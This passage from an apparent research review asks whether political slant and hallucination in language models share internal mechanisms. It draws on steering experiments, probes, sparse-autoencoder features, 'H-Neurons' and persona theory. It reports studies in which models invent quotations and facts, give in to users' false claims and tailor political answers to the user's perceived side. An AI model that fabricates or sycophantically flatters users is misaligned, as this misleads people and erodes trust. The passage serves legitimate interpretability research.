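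Steering experiments showed that the models use these features. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name direction, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that direction from the model's weights, so that no layer could write along it, the model declined far less often. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player it had otherwise declined to discuss. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was very strong, with added vectors about twice the length of x.

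Ferrando and colleagues also found part of the reason in the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some of these heads collect facts about a name. Adding the unknown-name direction made them draw less on the name, even when the model could normally recall facts about it.

The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they also controlled refusals in the finished chat model. Pretraining apparently produces a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training connects it to refusal. Fabrication and political lean both have roots in pretraining, but post-training uses the unknown-name signal to reduce fabrication, whereas in OLMo 3 it strengthened an existing political lean.

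### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

Researchers at Anthropic found a more complete version of this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post about similar experiments, describes it as a circuit in which features for known entities suppress a default refusal. One of the Anthropic examples is a request to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy:

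1. The format of a conversation between a user and an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. Left alone, they would make the model decline.
2. Karpathy's name is familiar, so it weakly activates features for known entities and known answers.
3. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model goes ahead with an answer.
4. The model has not retrieved a paper that Karpathy wrote. It does associate him with deep learning, so it names a famous deep-learning paper by other people.

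When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any steering, when they asked for a paper by a less well-known researcher. The model normally declined to say which sport someone named Michael Batkin plays, but when the researchers amplified the known-answer features, it named a sport, apparently at random.

This is only part of the explanation. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, and amplifying the unknown-name features didn't stop the model from answering a question about Michael Jordan. Familiarity also doesn't guarantee accuracy. According to the *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* post, Gemma 2 2B confidently places the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and steering works the same way on this error.

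In this circuit, familiarity affects whether the model answers, while other associations supply the content and could introduce a political lean. If someone asked how a famous senator voted on a forgotten bill, the senator's name would suppress the refusal, as Karpathy's did, and the model could then guess from the senator's party. If so, models should invent more votes for famous politicians than for obscure ones, whose names would not suppress the refusal. However, a chatbot could mention only higher pay as an effect of a minimum-wage rise even if the circuit worked correctly.

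Later studies have found more specific signs of fabrication. *HalluSAE* (2026) links two features to wrong numbers and two others to swapped names. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that signals statements unsupported by a retrieved document, and *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons whose activity predicts hallucination. Researchers could check whether any of these features or neurons are more active on one political side's false claims than on the other's.

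### Political position as a direction

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, searched the attention heads of three open models for signs of political position. They asked each model for a statement by each of 552 US politicians and supplied the opening words of the answer, "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activity of every head right after those words, then trained one probe per head, or 1,024 probes for Llama 2 7B.

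Each probe predicted a politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records on a scale from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). For politicians left out of the probe's training data, predictions from the best head in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the actual scores. When Kim and colleagues randomly shuffled the scores, the correlation was only about 0.15.

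A probe could do this by picking up facts that the model has memorised about each politician, so Kim and colleagues tested the same probes on news outlets. They had the models begin a report by each of 400 outlets and used the probes, without retraining, to predict the outlet's political slant. The predictions correlated with human ratings at between 0.72 and 0.80. The probes also gave sensible readings in the middle of an essay. In an essay on immigration, a probe scored the passage about benefits to the country as liberal and the passage about problems as conservative.

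Kim and colleagues then steered the models along these directions as they wrote 1,134 short statements on nine issues, and had GPT-4o rate the political slant of each statement. Its ratings agreed closely with those of ten human annotators. Steering strength correlated with rated slant at 0.61 for Llama 2 and about 0.4 for the other two models. The effect was most reliable on immigration and abortion and weakest on free speech and trust in science. Without steering, all three models were somewhat liberal on average.

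Two details connect this work to fabrication. Kim and colleagues probed the models' activity just before the models wrote a quotation for a named politician, and few of those quotations can have been real. Steering also worked on text about a 2023 car workers' strike, which happened after Llama 2's pretraining data ended. Llama 2 had no facts about the strike, so any details it gave must have been guesses, but steering could still influence which side the text took. This is what we would expect if a lean fills gaps in a model's knowledge. However, the study rated only the politics of the text, not its accuracy.

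A single left-right axis is a simplification, and Kim and colleagues warn that it may work poorly for less polarised countries. Nourji (2026) has since applied the method to the European Parliament. Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up distinct political concepts.

### Steering that produced invented quotations

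*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B and reports that pushing the model along it produced made-up quotations from politicians on the matching side. This is the most direct evidence so far linking slant and fabrication inside a model.

Tam ran the model on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and trained a probe at each layer to predict the author's party. The probes did little better than chance in the earliest layers but were consistently good from layer 14 onwards. Tam chose layer 18 for steering because enough layers remained after it for a change to affect the text. The probe at layer 18 scored a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time. This measure, the AUC, is 50% for random guessing.

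A sparse autoencoder partly showed what the direction contains. Of the ten features that best predicted party, five were recognisable talking points. The 30 tweets that most strongly activated a feature about voting rights and democracy were all Democratic, and the top 30 for a feature about the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy were all Republican. The direction therefore reflects which subjects each party tweets about as well as which positions it takes.

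Tam then had the model complete 150 openings on contested issues, either removing the direction or adding it with a strength of 15–30% of the length of x. Here are three of the results in brief:

| Opening | Direction removed | Pushed left | Pushed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would" | Worse for patients and doctors | Full insurance for every American | "A nightmare for taxpayers", in a quotation from the Republican Mo Brooks |
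| "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" | Good for low-paid workers, but with possible job losses | Higher pay for 41 million workers, citing the Economic Policy Institute | A cost of $1,200 per family, citing the Cato Institute |
| "Packing the Supreme Court would be" | A disaster for democracy, under the byline of Jonathan Turley | A "grave threat", in a quotation from Barack Obama | A power grab by Trump, followed by a defence of a 13-member court |

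The minimum-wage opening shows most clearly that steering can change which effects an answer covers. With the direction removed, the completion mentioned both the gain for workers and the risk to jobs, but steering either way along that direction produced a completion that gave only one side.

However, this one direction can't account for all of the model's unprompted slant. After Tam removed it, the Medicare completion was conservative, but the completion about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the default lean may be spread through the model's weights, that partisanship may take up more than one dimension, or that later layers may restore the signal. A simpler direction, the line between the average Republican tweet and the average Democratic one, had an AUC of only 0.715, which gives some support to the idea of several dimensions.

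The push to the right did not always move the text to the right, either. It produced arguments that enlarging the Supreme Court is constitutional and that repealing Obamacare would raise costs for people with existing illnesses. Such reversals may be common. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026), a study of steering methods, cites an earlier finding that a standard method moves 30–50% of inputs the wrong way. Tam's direction came from a trained probe instead, so the rate could differ.

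Tam also tried five questions without explicit political content. Asked for good places to move to, the model listed Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Answers about the American Dream and about young people also changed, but Tam judged that those about cars and home energy did not. These answers would be good examples of unprompted slant if they had come from an unmodified model. But Tam published one completion per question for each direction, and two samples from an unmodified model could also list different cities. Repeated sampling would show how much of the difference comes from the steering.

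### Where the invented quotations come from

Tam argues that the made-up quotations are "structured" fabrications, in which the model picks a real person from the appropriate side and attributes a plausible but invented statement to them. Tam distinguishes these from ordinary hallucinations, which the paper describes as random failures of recall.

The quotations are still hallucinations under the usual definition, because they are plausible and, as far as Tam could establish, nobody said them. Ordinary hallucinations also have structure. The paper wrongly attributed to Karpathy was in his field, and when researchers trained models on invented people, the wrong answers followed the surnames. A model making up a quotation about health policy might well attribute it to a politician with known views on the subject. So "structured" describes how the model chose the content and doesn't by itself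 point to a different mechanism.

A push to the left can also lead the model to quote a speaker from the left without giving him a left-wing position. In one example, the model quoted Obama, a Democrat, but had him oppose enlarging the Court, when a push to the left should have made him support it.

A harder question is whether the partisan direction caused the model to invent anything. The Turley byline is evidence against this, because it appeared when Tam had removed the direction. There are at least three possible sources of the inventions, and they predict different rates of invented quotations and bylines:

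| Source of the inventions | Unmodified model | Random direction added | Partisan direction added | Partisan direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partisan direction | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Any disturbance | Low | High | High | High |
| The openings themselves | High | High | High | High |

Tam reports no fabrication rate for any of these conditions, no completions from the unmodified model, and no test with random directions, so we can't tell which row is right.

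Disturbance is a plausible source, because models seem easy to push into fabrication. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that hallucination is among the behaviours steering most readily increases. But that study deliberately steered towards hallucination, and evidence on random pushes is mixed. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that random directions changed ratings of a model's behaviour by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used much stronger pushes and found that random directions reduced the variety of a Qwen model's vocabulary by a third.

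They also showed why a control must match the size of the disturbance. They suppressed three features of the Qwen model together and compared this with pushing the model in random directions that distorted its activity by the same amount. Suppressing the features filled unrelated answers, such as recipes, with placeholder text in 7 of 72 cases, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random directions. Llama 3.1 8B, the model Tam used, also showed a clear difference between feature directions and random ones. The choice of direction can therefore matter even when the size of the push is the same, but nobody has run this comparison on Tam's openings.

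The openings themselves may best explain the Turley byline. Removing a direction takes away only the part of x that lies along it, which is usually small, so it should disturb the model less than adding 15–30%. The openings are unfinished sentences, and several completions look like scraped web pages, with bylines, a publication time or a podcast episode description. The model was probably continuing an article, as a base model does, and articles about court reform contain bylines and quotations. The default refusal might also have been inactive without the conversation format. In the Anthropic experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to guess Michael Batkin's sport in a conversation, but when it had to finish a plain sentence about him, it wrote that he played pickleball.

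If this is right, the steering mainly changed whom the model quoted, and the model would have invented quotations without it. Counting invented quotations in the unmodified model's completions would be an easy test.

### Measuring both in the same model

A decisive experiment would use one model in which researchers have found both kinds of direction, such as Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues reproduced their familiar-name results in that model, and Tam found the partisan direction there.

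The first measurement is the overlap between the familiarity features and the partisan direction at the same layer, given by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. A much larger value would suggest shared machinery.

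Overlap between directions would not be enough to settle the question, however. Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviours, steered about 50 of them one at a time in three open models, and measured how steering each one affected the other 66. The similarity between directions explained at most 23% of these side effects. Many effects were also asymmetric. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18–26% of the pairs with clear effects both ways, the two effects had opposite signs.

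Researchers would therefore have to steer in both directions:

- Add or remove the familiarity features, then measure the political balance of answers to neutral questions, on both well-known and obscure subjects.
- Add or remove the partisan direction, then measure how often the model answers questions about unknown names and what share of its claims are false.

Each part needs an unmodified model and random pushes of the same size for comparison, and a count of errors per claim, not per answer. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, roughly the difference between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects. Kim and colleagues' models wrote longer statements on gun control and climate change when steered to the left. Longer answers have more room for false claims, so a push to the left could increase fabrication even if slant and fabrication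 have no special connection.

If slant and fabrication share a mechanism, intervening on either one should change the other more than a random intervention does. If slant only shapes what the model invents when it lacks knowledge, steering along the partisan direction should change which side the invented claims favour but not how many there are. Amplifying the familiarity signal should then produce more slanted falsehoods about obscure subjects without changing the balance of answers on familiar topics such as the minimum wage. The existing results fit this second pattern better, but they come from separate experiments, none of which measured both slant and fabrication.

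Nobody appears to have published the full experiment. The closest work is *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which steered small open models to reduce hallucination and measured what else changed. One test asked the models to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning opinion. Depending on the model and method, the answers moved by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left.

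Steering Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B away from contradicting a supplied text made both hallucinate less, but Gemma moved left politically and Llama moved right. If both models started left of centre, as most models do, Llama moved towards the centre and Gemma moved away from it. If slant and hallucination had a shared cause, we would expect both models to move towards the centre as they hallucinated less.

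This is only moderate evidence against a shared cause, because the steering changed much more than hallucination. The political shifts were especially erratic when Siu and colleagues dropped a filter that rejects steering with large effects on ordinary requests. In one version, Llama also became more willing to answer harmful requests and agreed more often with toxic statements about social groups. The researchers call their analysis descriptive and make no claim about what caused the shifts.

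They steered against demographic bias, which changed hallucination rates unpredictably in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They did not steer along a political direction.

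## Going along with the person who asks

A person who asks a chatbot for someone's birthday usually wants a date, not an admission that the model doesn't know it. A person who asks about a city's "job-killing" minimum-wage rise probably expects to hear that workers lost hours. If models tend to give people what they seem to want, that tendency could produce both an invented birthday and a one-sided answer about the wage rise.

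Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and they often attribute it to post-training, because raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Unlike ignorance or slanted training text, sycophancy depends on the user as well as the model, so a sycophantic model should answer the same question differently for different people.

### Neurons that predict invented answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University argue that models hallucinate because they comply too readily. The researchers looked for individual neurons that are active when a model gives a false answer. A neuron here is a unit in a layer that adds a fixed pattern to the layer's output in proportion to how active it is.

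They had each model answer trivia questions ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without once declining. For the tokens that contained the answer, they measured how much each neuron contributed:

contribution of neuron j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here h is the layer's output, h_j is the part of it that comes from neuron j, and the bars stand for length. They then trained a classifier to separate wrong answers from right ones and from the filler words around both. A penalty in the training pushed the classifier's weights for most neurons to zero, and the few neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They make up less than 0.1% of the neurons in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the published share works out to about nine of 459,000 neurons.

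The table gives the percentage of new answers that the classifier labelled correctly, where guessing would score 50%. The figures in brackets are for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
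| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

Llama 3.1 8B is an exception to Gao and colleagues' claim that H-Neurons beat random ones "across all models and evaluation settings". Its H-Neurons did worse than guessing on questions about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine. These questions are the clearest case of answering without knowledge. Tam found a partisan direction in the same model, so it would otherwise be convenient for studying both failures.

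To find out what the neurons do, the researchers multiplied the neurons' activity by a factor between 0 and 3 while the models ran. Amplifying it generally made models accept more false premises (such as that cats have feathers) and adopt more false information from a supplied passage. Models also abandoned more correct answers when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and gave more help with harmful requests. For each increase of 1 in the factor, these rates rose by an average of about 3 percentage points in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. The rise was not always steady. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, eventually went along with the user less often as amplification increased.

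Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when the response is false or unsafe. On this view, a model that guesses a birthday is complying with the user's expectation of an answer.

One of the four tests fits this conclusion badly. A model that answers from a supplied passage, even a false one, is doing what people normally want when they supply a document. By the usual standard for summaries, a model would be hallucinating if it ignored the passage. Amplifying the H-Neurons therefore made models more faithful to their source in this test.

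The neurons also predict errors in the base models, and post-training barely changed their weights. This is another difficulty for the idea that they are about pleasing the user, because a base model has no user. It continues text, and in most text an answer follows a question. The neurons may therefore reflect a tendency to supply whatever normally comes next, which can look like eagerness to please once the model is an assistant.

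### What later tests of the neurons found

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. The neurons again predicted hallucination. In Gemma 3 4B, the AUC (where 0.5 is chance) was 0.97 on biomedical questions, 0.81 on trivia and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine.

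But the particular neurons were not unique. Of the 22 the procedure selected in Gemma, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it left out, and rerunning it on resampled data gave partly different sets. This is a known weakness of the method. When many neurons carry the same information, a penalty that favours using few of them picks one more or less arbitrarily.

The neurons also had little effect on the answers. Switching off the H-Neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2% and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions from 48.6% to 47.7%. Cavus and colleagues point out that both drops are statistically significant and that random neurons from the same layers did not reproduce them. However, switching off random neurons also changed accuracy, to 48.2% in Gemma and 50.4% in MedGemma. The change in MedGemma was an increase of 1.8 points, twice the size of the drop from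 the H-Neurons. Doubling the H-Neurons' activity lowered accuracy in both models as well, which suggests that altering these neurons mildly disrupts the models in general more than it controls hallucination.

Switching off "hallucination neurons" made answers less accurate, possibly because of how the answers were scored. When Cavus and colleagues labelled answers to find the neurons, their automatic judge counted refusals as wrong. If the judge did the same in this experiment, accuracy could have fallen because the model refused more often instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues found the same scoring problem in most benchmarks. Without a separate count of refusals, we can't tell whether hallucination rose or fell.

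Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, studied five small models in six subject areas. They switched off the hallucination neurons in three of the models and found no clear causal effect. The hallucination rate changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Classifiers trained in one subject area had an average AUC of 0.78 there but only 0.56 in the other areas.

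Of Vaddi and Vaddi's six areas, everyday moral judgement is the closest to politics, and a classifier trained on trivia scored 0.63 on it, which is weak evidence of a common signal. But they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including mistakes about the sentiment of financial news, so their six areas may contain different kinds of error. Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions, and their classifiers transferred better, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.87.

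### Changing only who asks

The evidence that slant comes from pleasing people is of another kind. Here researchers leave the model alone and change the user.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The questions came from the Political Compass Test and two sets of Pew Research Center survey questions. In some versions, a sentence before the question identified the asker, for example "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The question and answer options stayed the same.

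For the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, they checked which party's supporters each answer was closer to:

| Asker | Share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not identified | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing models | Within 5 points of the above for each model |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

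A conservative asker moved all six models to the Republican side. A progressive asker moved them much less, partly because they were already close to the Democrats. Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the rightward shift was eight times as large, but the exact ratio is not very informative because the leftward shift was close to zero.

They suggest that models assume an unidentified asker wants a left-leaning answer. On 30 of the questions, they had the models state which option the asker wanted to hear before giving their own answer. The models chose the option favoured by Democrats 75% of the time for an unidentified asker, 87% for a progressive one and 19% for a conservative one. When the models described the likely asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar person, usually because of the multiple-choice format.

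This explanation would make much of the measured left lean a by-product of the test, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that an identified asker matters. The models gave the asker's preferred answer and their own in the same reply, and may have made the two match. When they placed the unidentified asker on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle.

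Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left moved furthest right when a conservative was asking, with a correlation of 0.80. With only six models, this correlation narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level. If a conservative asker brought every model to roughly the same position, the models that started further left would move further, whatever caused their initial slant.

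Another problem is that the cue "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the models were probably following an instruction to some extent, but they doubt that this explains the whole shift.

### Cues in the wording of a question

People also reveal their politics through the words they choose. *Framing the Narrative* tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one experiment, the researchers changed only a contested term, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". In another, they changed the question's premise, so that one version mentioned immigration's pressure on public services and the other its contribution to economic growth.

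The models tended to take the side that the wording suggested, which the researchers call ideological mimicry. On a five-point scale, answers to opposite versions of a question differed by an average of 0.74 points when the terms changed and 1.14 when the premises changed. These gaps are between two loaded questions, so the shift from a neutral question would be smaller. Changing the term alone reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

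The figure for premises is harder to interpret because models rated two different statements in the multiple-choice version. Someone can consistently agree both that immigration strains services and that it helps the economy, yet those answers would look like a change of position.

This kind of mimicry doesn't require any attempt to please. The phrase "illegal immigrants" occurs more often in texts that favour strict border policy, so a model that continues text in the style of its opening would drift towards that side. The researchers mention such associations as a possible cause but say their design can't identify the mechanism.

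Their third experiment comes closer to sycophancy, because it kept the survey questions neutral and added a short biography of the user. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference, so the models adapted mainly to the user's stated politics and much less to stereotypes about who holds which views.

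### Slant in real accounts

Few people state their party when they ask a question, but chatbots increasingly remember earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested whether this memory affects the answers real users get. In the four days before the November 2026 midterms, the Princeton team had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races ask political questions from their own accounts. They asked each question twice with the memory function on and twice with it off. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

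The duplicates matter because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. The team measured the difference in slant between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the difference between two answers under the same setting. The remaining difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations.

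These effects are small, and the team describes the analysis as preliminary. An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that every answer moved slightly or that one in thirty moved by three points. In one published example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

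That example is unusual, since the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in tone or sources, and attributed the slant to what the answers emphasised. This resembles the minimum-wage answer that mentions only higher pay. A Democrat and a Republican could each receive only true statements and still come away with different impressions of the same race.

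Differences in setup may explain why the effect in ChatGPT was much smaller than Törnberg and Schimmel's results might suggest. In their study, the asker stated a party just before the question, and the model had to pick an option. ChatGPT had to infer a user's politics from old conversations, many of which were probably about something else, and could answer at any length.

### What lean remains without a cue

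Slant that follows the user is not strictly unprompted, because the user has signalled a view. Memory is a borderline case, because the question may be neutral while information saved in the user's account signals a view. To explain strictly unprompted slant, we need to know how models answer when they have no such information.

Some lean remains, at least in multiple-choice tests. Törnberg and Schimmel tested models with three askers who stated no politics: an ordinary American, a student doing civics homework and a retiree. They measured how far the models' answers to the 30 most partisan questions were from Democrats' answers. A conservative asker increased this distance by 0.47, compared with 0.035 for the ordinary American, 0.032 for the retiree and essentially nothing for the student. With these three askers, the models stayed about as close to Democrats as they were when no asker was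 identified.

A habit of agreeing with every statement can't explain this lean either. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-leaning statements and 20 left-leaning ones in the Political Compass Test, so a model that agreed with everything would score slightly to the right, but all six models scored on the left.

There is less evidence from open answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had 13 models comment on short news items, each written to contain evidence for both sides. A panel of three models, two of them among the 13, judged the comments. When the models had no information about the user, 9% of their comments left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's. The share rose to 20% when the models received a description of the user's political type, and to 28% when the user argued for one side.

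The 9% is the most relevant figure for unprompted slant because it measures selection directly, but it has two limitations. The models had instructions to "provide an opinion", so even the baseline prompt was not a plain request for information. The rate also doesn't show which side the omissions favoured. If they were split evenly, there would be no consistent lean.

Sycophancy could still explain the remaining lean if models adapt their answers to an assumed user when the prompt doesn't say who is asking. The model would then be filling in a missing fact, as it does when it makes up a person's birthday, and stating the user's party would supply that fact. But we would still have to explain why the assumed user is on the left. The most likely sources of that assumption are the training text and the raters, which could also make a model lean left without it.

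### One tendency or several

An invented birthday and a slanted answer may both please someone, but a model that invents a birthday doesn't have the right date, whereas a sycophantic model often does have the right answer. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found that in 12 open models, many of the attention heads that respond to false statements in general also respond when a user makes a false claim, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its rate of agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging facts stayed at about 70%.

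This differs from the known-entity features, which can suppress a refusal when the model has nothing to report. When a user asks for an opinion, there may also be no fact to override. Pandey found that agreeing with opinions and agreeing with factual errors involve overlapping attention heads, but that these heads write in almost perpendicular directions in the two cases.

Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared giving in on facts with giving in on opinions. In their conversations, the assistant corrects a false claim or stays neutral on a contested question, the user objects, and the model holds its position or gives in. They trained probes to recognise giving in on facts, then tested them on opinions, where the probes' AUC was 0.91 in Gemma 3 12B but only 0.61 in Llama 3.1 8B. The steering directions for the two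 behaviours had a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, steering along the opinion direction changed how often the model gave in on opinions by 59 percentage points, while steering along the factual direction changed it by only 19.

Whether sycophancy about facts shares a mechanism with sycophancy about opinions depends on the model, and Baez and colleagues tested only two. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that other forms of sycophancy can also be separate, since researchers can steer a model's agreement with users independently of its praise for them.

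Adapting to a user's politics may not be a single tendency. Fu and colleagues ranked their 13 models twice, by how far they moved in response to a political label and to a stated opinion. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.76, so the models most affected by one cue tended to be the least affected by the other. Kimi K2.5 adapted strongly to labels but moved away from stated opinions, leaning left when the user argued for the right and vice versa. Llama 3.3 70B was among the most responsive to opinions and the least responsive to labels. If a general tendency to please users caused both responses, we would expect the rankings to agree.

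For sycophancy to be the common cause of hallucination and unprompted slant, three things must be true. The tendency that makes models guess must also make them give in to users on facts, and *H-Neurons* offers some evidence that it does. It must extend to opinions, and it may do so in Gemma 3 12B but probably doesn't in Llama 3.1 8B. It must also operate when the user has shown no opinion, and the only support for that is the idea of an imagined asker.

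Nobody appears to have tested H-Neurons on political answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies "political neurons" in Llama 3.1 8B, so researchers could check whether the two sets overlap. But finding no overlap would mean little, because many other neurons carry the same information as the H-Neurons.

Scaling the H-Neurons would be more informative in a model where they predict invention well, such as Gemma 3 27B. Researchers could ask about the city's minimum wage as a conservative, as a progressive and without stating a political identity. If a tendency to go along with the user causes both failures, turning the neurons down should reduce the number of invented figures and bring the answers given to the conservative and the progressive closer together. If the answer given to the user with no stated identity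 still mentioned only the higher pay, that slant would need another explanation.

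## Fabrication and slant as traits of a simulated character

Törnberg and Schimmel suggested that models give the answers an imagined asker would want. The slant could also come from an imagined speaker. A base model continues text, and most text has an author with certain opinions, habits and knowledge, so a good continuation is one that this author could have written. On this view, a chatbot's answers are those of a character, whose traits could cause both fabrication and slant. An expert who always has an answer ready would give a birthday without knowing it, and one with certain politics would mention the higher pay and leave out the lost hours.

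### Text as a character's lines

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) explain the idea with a simple chatbot built from a base model. A hidden opening text describes a helpful assistant and gives sample dialogue. The user's question comes next, and the model continues the script with what someone fitting the description would plausibly say.

The model doesn't settle on one character in advance, however. Shanahan and colleagues compare it to a player in the game of 20 questions who never picks an object. The chatbot only produces yes-or-no answers that are consistent with one another, and at the end it names an object that fits them. If the user regenerates that last reply, it may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, many characters fit the start of a conversation, and each new line rules some of them out. Shanahan and colleagues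 therefore distinguish the model, which they call a simulator, from the characters it simulates. We can write its output as a weighted average:

P(answer | text so far) = Σ P(character | text so far) × P(answer | character, text so far)

The sum runs over all the characters that fit the text. Suppose the text so far gives a weight of 70% to characters who would mention only the higher pay, and 30% to characters who would mention both effects of the wage rise. The model then gives a one-sided answer 70% of the time. Shanahan and colleagues do not claim that a model contains a list of characters, so the formula describes only the model's output.

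This adds to the idea that models reproduce their training text, because how much each part of that text influences the output depends on what kind of speaker the opening suggests. A view that is rare on the web overall could therefore dominate a model's answers if it is common among people who write the way an assistant does.

### Where slant fits among falsehoods

A person can say something false by making it up, by sincerely believing it or by setting out to deceive. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a model doesn't literally have beliefs or intentions but can play characters who have them. For example, a model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup may name France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion. A knowledgeable person in 2018 would have said the same in good faith. A model playing a dishonest car dealer might lie about a car's age to a buyer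 who knows only its mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only its age.

They suggest telling the cases apart by repeating the question and by changing the listener:

| | Same question again | Different listener |
|---|---|---|
| Making things up | Answer varies | Answer varies |
| False in good faith | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same |
| Playing a deceiver | Answer stays the same | Answer depends on what the listener knows |

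Unprompted slant is too consistent to be confabulation, which is making things up. It most resembles falsehood in good faith, since a character who sincerely holds one side's view would give much the same answer to everyone. Slant that follows the user's politics looks more like deception in the table, but a sycophantic answer adapts to what users want to hear, whereas the dealer exploits what buyers can't check.

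The idea of a character extends easily to the true answer that mentions only pay, even though that answer doesn't strictly fit any of the three, which all involve falsehoods. People with a view on the minimum wage choose which true facts to mention, and a model writing as such a person would mention the same ones.

Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models and say the effect of reinforcement learning on it is unclear. This is a serious gap for explaining slant, because post-training seems to strengthen it.

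### How post-training could select the assistant

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, have since extended the idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Training the model on an answer to a question should therefore make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

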